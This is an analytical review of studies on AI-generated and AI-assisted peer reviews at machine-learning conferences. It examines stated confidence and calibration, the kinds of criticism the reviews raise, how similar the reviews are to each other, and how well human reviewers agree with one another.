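### Did reviewers copy the model's number?

Sharma and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote the whole review, it almost always gave a confidence score of 4. They speculate that reviewers who use AI lower the score afterwards because they know they had help. A simpler explanation is that most of these reviewers never asked a model for a score.

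The spread of the confidence scores supports this. If a third of AI-assisted reviewers had copied a 4 from the model and the rest had answered like human reviewers, the average would have been 3.77, with a standard deviation of 0.67. The actual average was 3.61, with a standard deviation of 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 for human reviews. Some reviewers may have copied the model's confidence, but copying can't have been common unless the other reviewers' answers were unusually varied.

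The yearly totals don't show a shift towards 4 either. These percentages come from Wu and colleagues' counts for ICLR:

| Year | 1 or 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5.2% | 33.1% | 51.0% | 10.7% | 3.67 |
| 2023 | 7.8% | 32.7% | 48.1% | 11.4% | 3.63 |
| 2024 | 8.3% | 34.3% | 46.0% | 11.4% | 3.60 |
| 2025 | 6.9% | 32.5% | 47.4% | 13.2% | 3.67 |

The 2022 and 2023 reviews predate ChatGPT. By Sharma and colleagues' measure, more than a quarter of reviews were AI-assisted in 2025, yet average confidence was the same as in 2022 and a smaller share of reviewers rated their confidence 4.

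We can learn little from these figures about reviewers who have a model write everything. ICLR 2026 has the best data on them, because its reviews and Pangram's labels are public. Researchers could compare the stated confidence of fully generated reviews with that of human reviews of the same papers. If many reviewers who submit fully generated reviews also copy the model's scores, their stated confidence should cluster at 4.

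### Longer reviews from the least confident reviewers

Wu and colleagues found that reviews with a stated confidence of 1 grew longer after 2023 at both ICLR and NeurIPS. At ICLR, reviews at every other confidence level had been getting longer but then started getting shorter. They infer that language models help low-confidence reviewers learn about unfamiliar topics and write better-informed reviews.

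The length of a review is weak evidence for that. Sentences that summarise the paper became more common at every confidence level, especially level 1, and a model can write such a summary for someone who hasn't understood the paper. Only 87 of 18,560 ICLR reviews in 2023 and 149 of 42,571 in 2025 were at level 1, so a few very long reviews could change the average. The comparison also covers all reviews from before and after ChatGPT, not just those that a detector flagged, so something other than AI may have contributed.

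Confident reviewers used to write more complex sentences and rely less on common two- and three-word phrases than unsure reviewers did, but these differences shrank in the ICLR reviews for 2024 and 2025. The writing therefore gives area chairs fewer clues that a reviewer doesn't know enough to judge a paper.

Among reviews flagged as AI-assisted, stated confidence was also almost unrelated to the topics a review covered. Wu and colleagues correlated confidence with how often the review mentioned each of eight aspects of a paper, such as originality, soundness and clarity, and found no correlation stronger than 0.04.

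### Models that write the whole review state more confidence

When GPT-4o reviewed ICLR 2025 papers for Sharma and colleagues, its stated confidence was 0.36 points above the human average for human-written papers and 0.14 points above it for AI-assisted papers. The gap was smaller for AI-assisted papers because human reviewers were more confident about them, while GPT-4o's confidence barely changed. If GPT-4o's confidence was 4 for both kinds of paper, the human averages were 3.64 and 3.86, almost exactly the averages for human reviewers in the wider ICLR data.

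One possible reason is that 4 is the most common human answer. A model that gives the most typical answer to the form's confidence question would write 4 regardless of the paper.

Reviews written by other models also have higher confidence scores than human reviews. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models write 11,000 reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers, and all five models' scores were above the human median. The gap was about 1.1 points for a small Qwen model, but only 0.15 to 0.39 points for GPT-5 on NeurIPS papers.

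*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared models with human reviewers on papers from ICLR 2023, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2022. Most models' stated confidence was 0.3 to 0.8 points higher than humans', and for two Qwen models the gap was more than a point on ICLR papers. High confidence was more consistent across models than high ratings. GPT-5.4 rated ICLR papers about half a point lower than humans did, but according to the study, even strict models may state more confidence than human reviewers.

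### Ten reviews with a confidence of 4

A higher confidence score is a problem only if the reviewer's accuracy isn't correspondingly higher. Suppose a model reviews ten papers, states a confidence of 4 each time, and is right about six of them. A review counts as right here if its rating falls on the same side of the acceptance threshold as the consensus of the paper's human reviewers.

Whether that is overconfident depends on what a 4 promises, and the form doesn't attach a percentage to it. Human reviewers can provide a standard. Suppose that people who enter a 4 match the consensus of their colleagues 70% of the time. By that standard, the model's 4 is worth ten percentage points less than a human's. (Ten reviews are far too few to establish this, because six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The consensus can also be wrong.)

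An area chair who knew about this gap could correct for it by reading the model's 4 as "right 60% of the time". Telling which four of the ten reviews are wrong is harder, and the confidence score can't help because it is the same for all ten.

Human reviewers' numbers could do better. Suppose ten of them enter a 3, ten a 4 and ten a 5, and that 5, 7 and 9 of these reviews are right. Before looking at the confidence, the odds that a review is right are 21 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a confidence of c:

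odds after = odds before × P(c | right) / P(c | wrong).

A confidence score of 5 appears on 9 of the 21 right reviews and 1 of the 9 wrong ones, so it raises the odds that a review is right to 9 to 1. A score of 3 lowers the odds to even. The model gives a 4 whether it is right or wrong, so its score doesn't change the odds.

Better calibration alone wouldn't solve this. If the model rated its confidence 4 on every review and were right on seven papers out of ten, its score would match the human standard but wouldn't help tell good reviews from bad ones. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated in a town where it rains on 30% of days, but the forecast doesn't help people tell which days will be rainy.

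### Weighting reviews by confidence

An area chair, or a script that sorts papers, might weight each rating by its stated confidence:

weighted average = Σ(confidence × rating) / Σ(confidence).

Weighting ratings by confidence can reduce the influence of human reviewers who are honest about what they didn't understand. Suppose three people rate a paper 4 on the 2026 scale, with confidences of 2, 3 and 3, and a model rates it 8 with a confidence of 4. Weighting raises the average from 5 to 5.33, because the model gets a third of the total weight instead of a quarter.

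The typical effect is much smaller. If the three human reviewers have the average human confidence of 3.66, a model with a confidence of 4 gets 26.7% of the weight. If the model's rating is three points above the others, the weighted average is only 0.05 points higher than the plain average. Most of the increase comes from the inflated rating itself. ICLR doesn't use such a formula, and its decisions have varied little with stated confidence.

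Reviewers give a confidence score of 1 to warn area chairs to find another reviewer. A model that always answers 4 could do harm, because a reviewer who should give a 1 might copy the 4, and the area chair would not get the warning.

### Do models' errors shrink as their confidence rises?

Akella and colleagues tested this on 28,033 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. Five models that anyone can download and run rated papers from the title, abstract and keywords alone. Those five and four others, including models from DeepSeek and OpenAI, then reviewed the full text. The researchers prompted the models for a rating and a confidence score, both from 1 to 10.

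For each review, they plotted the stated confidence against the model's rating minus the median human rating. If a model's confidence were informative, the ratings in its most confident reviews would be within about one point of the human rating, and its confidence would be lower when the error was larger. None of the models showed this pattern. Given the full text, the models nearly always stated a confidence between 7 and 10, whether their rating matched the human one or was several points too high. The models designed to reason step by step did no better than the others.

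With only the abstract, the models gave a wider range of confidences, from about 5 to 10, but a lower number still didn't reliably signal a larger error. Access to the full text made all five models more confident without making them much more accurate:

| Model | Average error, abstract only | Average error, full text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2.73 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.90 | 2.82 |
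| Nemotron-Super-49B | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| Tulu-3-70B | 3.50 | 3.09 |

Llama-3.3's ratings moved further from the human ratings as its confidence rose. The abstract-only and full-text results aren't exactly comparable, because the models rated the paper's idea under the abstract-only prompt, while the full-text prompt also covered the whole paper.

The errors were largest on weak papers. Given the full text, the nine models missed the human rating by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that human reviewers rated 3 or lower, but by about 1 point or less on papers rated 7 or higher. The smaller errors don't show that the models judged strong papers well, because their average ratings were between 7.6 and 9.0, and a program that rated every paper 8 would produce the same pattern.

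Akella and colleagues also tried a prompt in which they described each rating level and told the models that most papers should get between 4 and 7. This cut the average error from 1.88 to 1.13 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Qwen3-Next-80B. None of their prompts described the confidence levels, whereas ICLR's form ties each one to what the reviewer understood or checked. Models might use the confidence scale more carefully if they were given those descriptions, although GPT-4o had the official wording and still chose a confidence of 4 almost every time.

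Akella and colleagues judged the relationship between confidence and error from plots and did not report a correlation coefficient, so they could have missed a weak relationship. They also held human reviewers to a lower standard, because they showed that humans use more of the confidence scale but did not show that confident humans are closer to the consensus. Confident human reviewers may not deserve much extra trust either, since their agreement with each other has been falling.

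### Does the prose sound more certain?

There is little evidence on assertive wording. Wu and colleagues counted auxiliary verbs, partly because these can indicate how tentative a writer is. But auxiliaries include "has" and "is" as well as "may" and "could", so the count is a poor measure of hedging. Their results also conflict, because they describe a decline in auxiliaries at both conferences after language models appeared, but an increase when they split the reviews by confidence level.

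In Żurawicki and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5's reviews averaged 1,449 tokens and human reviews averaged 532. GPT-5's reviews were also harder to read, scoring 21 against 39 on a standard scale where higher means easier. A long, dense review may seem authoritative, but neither figure measures how firmly a review states its claims.

Some habits of AI reviewers even suggest less confidence. Baumann and colleagues found the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in GPT-5.1's reviews of 13.3% of papers. Claude's most common phrase was "how does the method handle", which appeared in its reviews of 21.7% of papers. Both phrases introduce questions rather than verdicts. A better test of confidence would count words such as "may" and "clearly" in human and AI-written reviews of the same papers, as Macharla Vasu and colleagues did for hedging in the papers themselves.

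### Which AI reviews are overconfident

The criticism that AI reviews are overconfident applies best to reviews generated for studies. Most of the tested models express more confidence than people do, and there is fairly good evidence that nine open-weight models can make large errors even when their stated confidence is high. These tests date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they don't settle whether the models reviewers can use now are overconfident.

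The evidence suggests that people who submit AI-assisted reviews, by contrast, state about the same confidence as other reviewers, or slightly less. They could still be badly calibrated, because an average doesn't show whether the more confident reviewers are right more often. Fully generated reviews that people submit could resemble either group, depending on how many reviewers copy the model's scores. If an area chair learns that a model supplied a review's confidence score, the safest course is to ignore that score.

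## Which flaws the reviews raise and how serious they say the flaws are

A common complaint about AI-written reviews is that they list standard criticisms without engaging with the paper. Such criticisms give area chairs little that they can check. In most studies, AI-written reviews have contained less about novelty and clarity than human-written reviews and have been more similar to each other. The differences are much smaller between the AI-written and human-written reviews submitted to conferences.

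### Standard and specific criticisms

A hypothetical paper is about getting language models to do arithmetic. The model answers each problem five times, and the authors train a second program to pick the best answer. They report that accuracy rises from 62% to 71%.

One reviewer writes that the experiments cover only two datasets and lack an ablation. That is a checklist-style flaw, because the same sentence would fit thousands of papers. Another reviewer points out that, according to the appendix, the authors counted a problem as solved if any of the five answers was right. The second program therefore has no effect on the 71%. This criticism is specific to this paper, and a reviewer has to compare the appendix with the main claim to make it.

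A complaint about a missing baseline can be harder to classify. Suppose a reviewer asks for a comparison with always choosing the most common of the five answers, because if that also reaches 71%, the trained program adds nothing and the main result fails. Missing baselines are among the most standard complaints, but this reviewer names the comparison and explains why the result depends on it.

Most studies of review content record only the topic of a criticism. They would put this request in the same category as a bare demand for "more baselines", so a review full of standard topics may still be good.

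### Models praise novelty but rarely attack it

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models* (2025), Shin, Tang and colleagues sorted each point in a review by its target (the part of the paper it is about, such as the method, the experiments or prior research) and its aspect (whether it judges validity, novelty, clarity or impact). Two of the researchers labelled 327 points by hand, and the model o3-mini labelled the rest after its labels had closely matched theirs.

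They then compared eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, with human experts on nearly 700 rejected ICLR papers from 2021 to 2024. The experts' points came from the metareviews, with details added from the individual reviews, so they include only the points that area chairs thought worth repeating.

Shin and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For novelty, for example, precision (P) is how often the experts also criticised novelty when the model did, and recall (R) is how often the model criticised novelty when the experts did. Both equal 1 when the model and the experts agree perfectly.

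DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini and Llama 405B each had an F1 of 0.95 for weaknesses in validity. For weaknesses in novelty, F1 was 0.12 for DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini and 0.01 for Llama. All eight models often praised papers for their novelty but rarely criticised them for lacking it.

A model could get the F1 of 0.95 without judging individual papers. If experts criticise validity in 90% of papers, a model that criticises it in every review has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95.

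The score for novelty may be low because the models in this test saw only the paper. A reviewer can tell from the paper alone that an ablation is missing, but needs to know the earlier work to argue that an idea is not new.

### Newer models differ widely

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, repeated the comparison with newer models and the same review prompt. They measured how far each model's mix of criticisms was from the experts' mix with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

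Σ p log(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of criticisms that the two groups devote to a category. It is 0 when the mixes are identical. As an invented example, suppose experts devote 50% of their criticisms to validity, 25% to novelty and 25% to clarity, and a model's shares are 80%, 5% and 15%. The divergence is then about 0.30 with natural logarithms.

| Model | Divergence in targets | Divergence in aspects |
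|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.054 | 0.441 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.227 | 0.190 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.108 | 0.491 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.142 | 0.171 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.047 | 0.090 |

GPT-5.1 differed more from the experts in which aspects it criticised than the much older GPT-4o mini did. GPT-5.1 concentrated on validity, while the experts gave more weight to novelty and clarity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came much closer to the experts' balance of criticisms, so not all language models focus so heavily on validity. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

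The models differ from human reviewers more consistently on clarity. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested 12 models on 898 papers, and nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did. The gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5 mini. Several models devoted a larger share to reproducibility instead, and GPT-4.1 mini's share was 13 points above the human one.

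The prompt may explain some of this, because it listed reproducibility among the six dimensions for the models to assess. But Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, found a similar contrast when they let GPT-5 mini choose its own topics. In reviews of 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, human reviewers emphasised novelty and clear presentation more, while the model focused on empirical rigour and technical implementation.

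Revised papers also contain fewer unclear passages for models to criticise. Shin and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding accepted papers, for which OpenReview provides the final version.

### Missing baselines and computing costs

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez derived their categories from the reviews. They took every weakness that the human and AI reviews raised in the study's 300 ICLR 2026 papers and converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorted the weaknesses into 14 groups, and the researchers read examples to name the groups.

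Six of the themes concern experiments: weak comparisons with baselines, experiments too narrow for the paper's claims, small-scale tests, unreliable benchmarks or metrics, missing ablations, and poor statistics. The others are weak theory, unclear writing, computing requirements, practical limitations, reward design in reinforcement learning, incomplete security tests, and two kinds of limited novelty, one of them specific to diffusion and flow-based models.

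GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 complained about missing or weak baselines more often than human reviewers did. Human reviewers more often said that a paper had not analysed its computing requirements. Both groups raised several of the same main themes.

The study found that people and models prefer different standard complaints. The models' emphasis on baselines does not show that their reviews are more generic, because the complaint people favour, that the paper does not report running time, would also fit thousands of papers.

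The 14 themes are also somewhat arbitrary. The usual method for choosing the number of themes did not produce a clear number, and some themes reflect a paper's topic more than its flaws. For example, a security paper is bound to get more complaints about security tests.

### How closely the reviews engage with the paper

A review's references to particular figures, tables, sections or equations are a better sign of its specificity than the topics it covers. Żurawicki and colleagues counted these references in their generated reviews and in human reviews of the same papers. They also had a model check whether each review engaged with an equation or formal result. For the 2025 papers, they split the reviews into individual criticisms and measured how many of the human reviewers' criticisms each model also raised.

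| Reviewer | Weaknesses per review | Human weaknesses also raised | References per 1,000 tokens | Reviews engaging with mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.6 | – | 4.2 | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 10.2 | 93% | 1.7 | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9 | 84% | 4.4 | 69% |
| OpenReviewer | 6.3 | 73% | 4.1 | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.1 | 77% | 0.8 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.3 | 70% | 1.3 | 29% |

The rates per 1,000 tokens are the average number of references divided by the average length. GPT-5 referred to parts of the paper about as often per review as humans did, but its reviews were almost three times as long, so its rate was lower. It still engaged with the mathematics far more often than humans did, and it raised nearly everything they raised. The complaint about generic reviews fits Gemma and DeepSeek better than GPT-5. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on real reviews, came closest to the human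 pattern.

A high share in the third column is partly the result of listing many weaknesses. GPT-5 raised almost twice as many weaknesses as the human reviews contained, so roughly half of its points had no human counterpart. Żurawicki and colleagues did not measure how many of one human reviewer's points another human would raise, so it is unclear whether 93% or even 70% is high.

None of the four general-purpose models cited other papers in a standard format, though human reviewers rarely did either, averaging 0.11 citations per review. This count misses informal mentions, but it is consistent with the models' weakness on novelty, since a reviewer who says an idea is old should name the earlier paper.

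### What AI-assisted reviews discuss

Wu and colleagues used a trained classifier to sort sentences from submitted reviews into eight categories, including summary, originality, clarity, soundness and substance (whether the paper contains enough work). They compared 9,775 AI-assisted reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 with the same number of human reviews.

The AI-assisted reviews gave more space to summary and substance and less to originality and clarity. Requests for more experiments count as substance, so this pattern resembles the one researchers found in reviews generated for studies. Wu and colleagues found little difference in a similar comparison of 5,884 AI-assisted NeurIPS reviews. They suggest this is because nearly all the NeurIPS reviews were of accepted papers.

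The ICLR result is weak evidence about AI because the human reviews came from ICLR 2023, before ChatGPT. Anything else that changed between the years could have caused the difference. For instance, ICLR's 2023 review form had a separate box for clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. The 2024 form dropped it, which alone could have reduced comments on originality and clarity. Wu and colleagues report both more and less attention to replicability in the AI-assisted reviews, so that part of their result is unusable.

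### How similar the reviews are to each other

If AI reviewers rely on the same complaints, their reviews should resemble each other. Baumann and colleagues tested this with embeddings. For two reviews with embeddings u and v, they calculated the cosine similarity,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction.

*IntraSim* is the average similarity over all pairs of reviews of the same paper, so a paper with four reviews contributes six pairs. A high value suggests that a second review adds little to the first. *InterSim* is the average similarity over pairs of reviews of different papers, and a high value suggests that reviewers write much the same thing whatever paper they are reading.

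Baumann and colleagues compared the submitted ICLR 2026 reviews that Pangram had labelled fully AI-generated with all the other submitted reviews. The study-generated reviews are those that GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for the researchers' sample of 60 papers.

| Comparison | AI-written | Human or other |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted reviews, different papers | 0.486 | 0.467 |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.495 | 0.471 |
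| Study-generated reviews, same paper | 0.882 | 0.811 |
| The same, weaknesses and questions only | 0.835 | 0.658 |
| Study-generated by GPT-5.1, different papers | 0.646 | 0.470 |
| Study-generated by Claude, different papers | 0.553 | 0.470 |

Among submitted reviews, fully generated ones are only slightly more alike than the others. If the similarities follow two bell curves of equal width, a random pair of fully generated reviews is more alike than a random pair of other reviews about 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Part of the gap comes from length, because the fully generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. Among reviews of 261 to 672 words, the gap shrank by about half, with a similarity of 0.480 for fully generated reviews and 0.471 for the others.

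Reviews generated for the study differ much more clearly from human ones. By the same calculation, the two models' reviews of the same paper are more alike than two human reviews about 85% of the time. Removing the summaries and strengths widens the gap, because human reviewers describe a paper in similar terms but criticise different things, while the models' criticisms are almost as similar as their full reviews.

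### Stock phrases

Baumann and colleagues searched for repeated phrases of at least six words. They found stock questions, which GPT-5.1 asked about 13.3% of the papers and Claude about 21.7%. Many of the other frequent phrases would also suit any paper. For example, GPT-5.1 wrote "limited analysis of failure modes and" for 10% of the papers, and Claude wrote "how sensitive is the method to the choice of" for 13.3%.

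One of the most common phrases in a sample of 2,000 fully AI-generated reviews that people had submitted was "rather than introducing a fundamentally new", which suggests that at least some of these reviews criticize a paper's originality. No phrase appeared in more than 0.8% of the sample, compared with a maximum of 0.5% for other submitted reviews.

The contrast with the study-generated reviews is partly due to the study's design. Both models got the same prompt for every paper, while reviewers at a conference use different models and prompts, and some edit the result. A conference that ran one model with one prompt on every submission would probably get reviews more like those in the experiment. The generated reviews also averaged 1,341 words, which leaves more room for repetition. The sample was only 60 papers, so 13.3% is eight papers.

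### What similarity does not show

Embeddings capture a text's subject and wording better than its argument. In the arithmetic example, "a simple vote explains the improvement" and "a simple vote does not explain the improvement" would probably get similar embeddings, although they contradict each other. Two reviewers can also make the same point in such different words that their embeddings have low similarity. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the diversity of arguments directly.

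Agreement may also be a good sign. If the authors did count a problem as solved when any of five answers was right, every careful reviewer should point this out. High similarity is a problem when the shared criticism is trivial or wrong, or when all the reviewers overlook the same flaw.

For submitted reviews, Baumann and colleagues report only the similarity between reviews of different papers, so their results don't show whether two fully generated reviews of the same submission repeat each other. An area chair with two such reviews would want to know this.

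### Major and minor flaws

ICLR's form has a single box for weaknesses and doesn't ask which ones are decisive. A reviewer can list a typo and a fatal error side by side, and the area chair has to work out their importance from the wording.

Some evidence suggests that AI reviews are poor at judging how serious flaws are. In 2026, the AAAI conference gave authors a fully AI-generated review alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that survey participants judged the AI reviews more likely than the human ones to overemphasise minor issues. Authors may be inclined to call any criticism of their work minor, but they would presumably do the same with human reviews.

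Baumann and colleagues also had the two models review their own paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed nine weaknesses without ranking them and rated the paper 7.5 out of 10. At least three of the nine repeated limitations that the authors discuss in an appendix: they tested few models, relied on Pangram's labels and used embeddings, an imperfect measure of diversity. Models may do this often. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* cites a finding by Ye and colleagues that models are 4.5 times as likely as humans to repeat limitations that authors have already disclosed.

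Wording can be a misleading guide to severity. According to a checklist of reviewer behaviour in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026), reviewers who intend to accept a paper tend to present its weaknesses as questions or ideas for future work. A favourable reviewer might describe a missing ablation as "interesting to see", while a hostile one might call it "a serious omission". A researcher who grades flaws by their wording would then partly be measuring the reviewer's overall rating again.

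Teo and colleagues graded a flaw's severity by its distance from the paper's main claims, rather than by the review's wording. They had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and then planted contradictions in the text. A contradiction in a main claim has a distance of 0, and one in a minor implementation detail might be five steps away. All the reviewing systems they tested were generally better at noticing contradictions close to a main claim. So models do catch serious errors, even if their reviews give too much space to small ones.

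### Whether the criticism fits the rating

A review can criticize a paper harshly and still recommend accepting it. Every paper in Shin and colleagues' comparison had been rejected, but GPT-4o recommended rejecting only 28% of them, o1 only 3%, and Llama 70B fewer than 1%. DeepSeek-R1 listed strengths and weaknesses that were closest to the experts', but it recommended rejecting only 24%. These models could name many of the right kinds of problems without judging them serious enough to reject the paper.

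The models also gave about as many strengths as weaknesses, with little variation from paper to paper, while the experts averaged 1.8 strengths and 3.6 weaknesses per paper. The prompt encouraged this even split by showing three slots for each, and the Llama models gave an average of 3.2 of each.

*Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) tested five models on 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The models were good at describing and praising papers but poor at identifying weaknesses and at adjusting their feedback to a paper's quality. The study included only papers on which the human reviewers largely agreed, so differences in quality should have been easier to spot than usual.

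The number of weaknesses in a human review is also a poor guide to the paper's quality, and the weight reviewers give each one matters more. In Żurawicki and colleagues' data, human reviews listed an average of 5.9 weaknesses for rejected papers and 5.2 for accepted ones.

Newer models may give ratings that better match their criticisms. In Guo's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings fit its criticisms much better than Opus 4.6's ratings fit its own.

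For AI-assisted reviews, where a person enters the rating, Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the rating and how often a review mentioned each of their eight categories (the strongest was 0.06). They take this as an encouraging sign that reviewers use models for writing and not for judging. But their counts combine praise with criticism. A reviewer who praises a paper's originality and one who criticizes it both mention originality, so the correlation could be near zero even if every rating matched its review perfectly.

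### Human reviewers use checklists too

Standard complaints are not new. The checklist in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* lists missing baselines, too few datasets and omitted ablations as issues that reviewers commonly raise. Conferences encourage this style of reviewing. Shin and colleagues collected 243 separate items from nine sets of guidelines for writing and reviewing AI papers, and the ICLR instructions that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez put in their prompt ask for lists of strong and weak points that are as comprehensive as possible. A model that produces a long list of standard complaints may just be following the instructions given to human reviewers.

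Submitted reviews have also become less specific. Żurawicki and colleagues counted 2.9 references to figures, equations and other parts of the paper in the average ICLR review in 2022, 2.5 in 2023 and 2.1 in 2025. AI can't have caused the drop between 2022 and 2023, which came before ChatGPT, but it may have contributed to the later one.

This is a good reason not to treat a request for more baselines as a sign that a model wrote the review. Several models may still provide fewer independent opinions than several people. The low similarity of human criticisms suggests that three people working from the same checklist notice different problems, while models appear more likely to pick the same items.

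How generic an AI review is also depends on how people set up the model. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* describes MARG, a system in which several copies of a model divide up the paper and take on different roles. MARG's developers, D'Arcy and colleagues, report that this cut the share of generic comments from 60% to 29%. Without a comparable count for human reviews, we can't tell whether 29% is higher or lower than the human share.

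## How well the scores agree with acceptance decisions

The most common way to test a reviewer's rating is to compare it with the conference's decision. No reviewer can match every decision, because each decision depends on a few people who often disagree, and a different few might have decided otherwise.

### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two independent committees to measure how much its decisions depend on the reviewers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the 2014 results. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

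The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, report that the two committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. Two committees that accepted the same number of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses this as the share of chance disagreement that the committees avoided:

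κ = 1 − 23.0 / 35.1 = 0.34.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed least about orals and spotlights, the small groups of papers that NeurIPS highlights.

The percentages alone can be misleading. Each committee accepted roughly 23% of the papers, so rejecting every paper would have agreed with either committee's decisions about 77% of the time, as often as the two committees agreed with each other, but with a κ of 0.

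### How much two ICLR reviewers agree

*DeepInstructor* (2026) compares about 112,000 pairs of ICLR reviewers who rated the same paper on the even-numbered scale. The two reviewers gave the same rating in 34% of pairs, were one level apart in 46%, and were at least two levels apart in 20%. For just over half of the papers, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart.

Arbuzov and colleagues use a simple model to follow this disagreement over time. Each reviewer's opinion of a paper is x = s + e, where s is what the paper's reviewers have in common and e is that reviewer's own deviation. If s has a variance of 1 and e has a variance of v, two opinions of the same paper correlate at

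1 / (1 + v).

For ratings given before the discussion with authors, v rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.19. In a simulated ICLR 2027, new reviewers would accept 47% of the accepted papers again, compared with 56% in a simulated ICLR 2023. Much of that drop comes from ICLR's coarser scale and fewer reviews per paper in 2027.

Disagreement between reviewers of the same paper did not increase, at least up to 2025. Papers became harder to tell apart by their scores because fewer received clearly high ratings and more were near the acceptance line. AI-assisted reviews may have contributed, since their scores are more often in the middle of the scale, but Arbuzov and colleagues had no data on which reviews were AI-assisted.

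Published correlations between ICLR reviewers vary a lot, mainly because some studies use ratings from before the discussion and others use final ones. These correlations between recorded ratings are slightly lower than the model's because reviewers have to round each opinion to one of the few levels on the form.

| Two reviewers' ratings of the same paper | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, before discussion, all reviewed papers | 0.19 |
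| ICLR 2025, before discussion, without withdrawn papers | 0.15 |
| ICLR 2025, after discussion, without withdrawn papers | 0.33 |
| ICLR 2026, before discussion | 0.18 |
| ICLR 2027, before discussion | 0.16 |

The 2026 figure is from Baumann and colleagues and the others are from Arbuzov and colleagues.

### The highest correlation a perfect judge could reach

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, estimated the reliability of a single ICLR 2025 rating, the share of the variation that comes from differences between papers, at 0.327. Their figure is almost the same as the after-discussion correlation in the table. Averaging n reviewers with reliability r raises it to

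R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r),

which is 0.663 for the four or so reviewers that a paper gets. A perfect judge of whatever the reviewers agree on would correlate with their average at √R, or about 0.81. The rest is noise that nobody can predict.

The ceiling also depends on the research area. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, found that the average human rating at ICLR 2024 had a reliability of 0.73 for papers on generative models but only 0.60 for papers on societal issues, which included safety. AI models also agreed less with human reviewers about how to rank the papers on societal issues.

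*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes a similar point about research funding. Where experts agree only weakly with each other, a weak correlation between a model and an expert doesn't prove that the model is inadequate. But a perfect judge would correlate more strongly with each expert than the experts do with each other, because its scores would contain no noise. If two reviewers correlate at 0.18, a perfect judge would correlate with each of them at √0.18, or about 0.42.

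### Level, rank and AUC

Reviewers can agree on how good papers are in absolute terms (level agreement) or on which papers are better than others (rank agreement). In this invented example, a conference accepts papers A and B and rejects the other three. A rating of 6 or more means the reviewer recommends acceptance.

| Paper | Decision | Average human rating | Lenient reviewer | Erratic reviewer |
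|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| B | Accept | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| C | Reject | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | Reject | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| E | Reject | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The lenient reviewer's ratings average 8, while the human ratings average 5. The lenient reviewer recommends accepting every paper, so it matches only two of the five decisions. The erratic reviewer's ratings average 5, the same as the human average, and match three decisions.

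Spearman's rank correlation measures rank agreement:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a paper's positions in the two rankings and n is the number of papers. The lenient reviewer ranks all five papers as the humans do, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1. For the erratic reviewer, the squared differences add up to 20 and ρ is 0.

AUC measures how well a reviewer's ranking matches the decisions. There are six ways to pair an accepted paper with a rejected one. The lenient reviewer rates the accepted paper higher in all six, for an AUC of 1. The erratic reviewer does so in three, for an AUC of 0.5, which is what random guessing would give on average.

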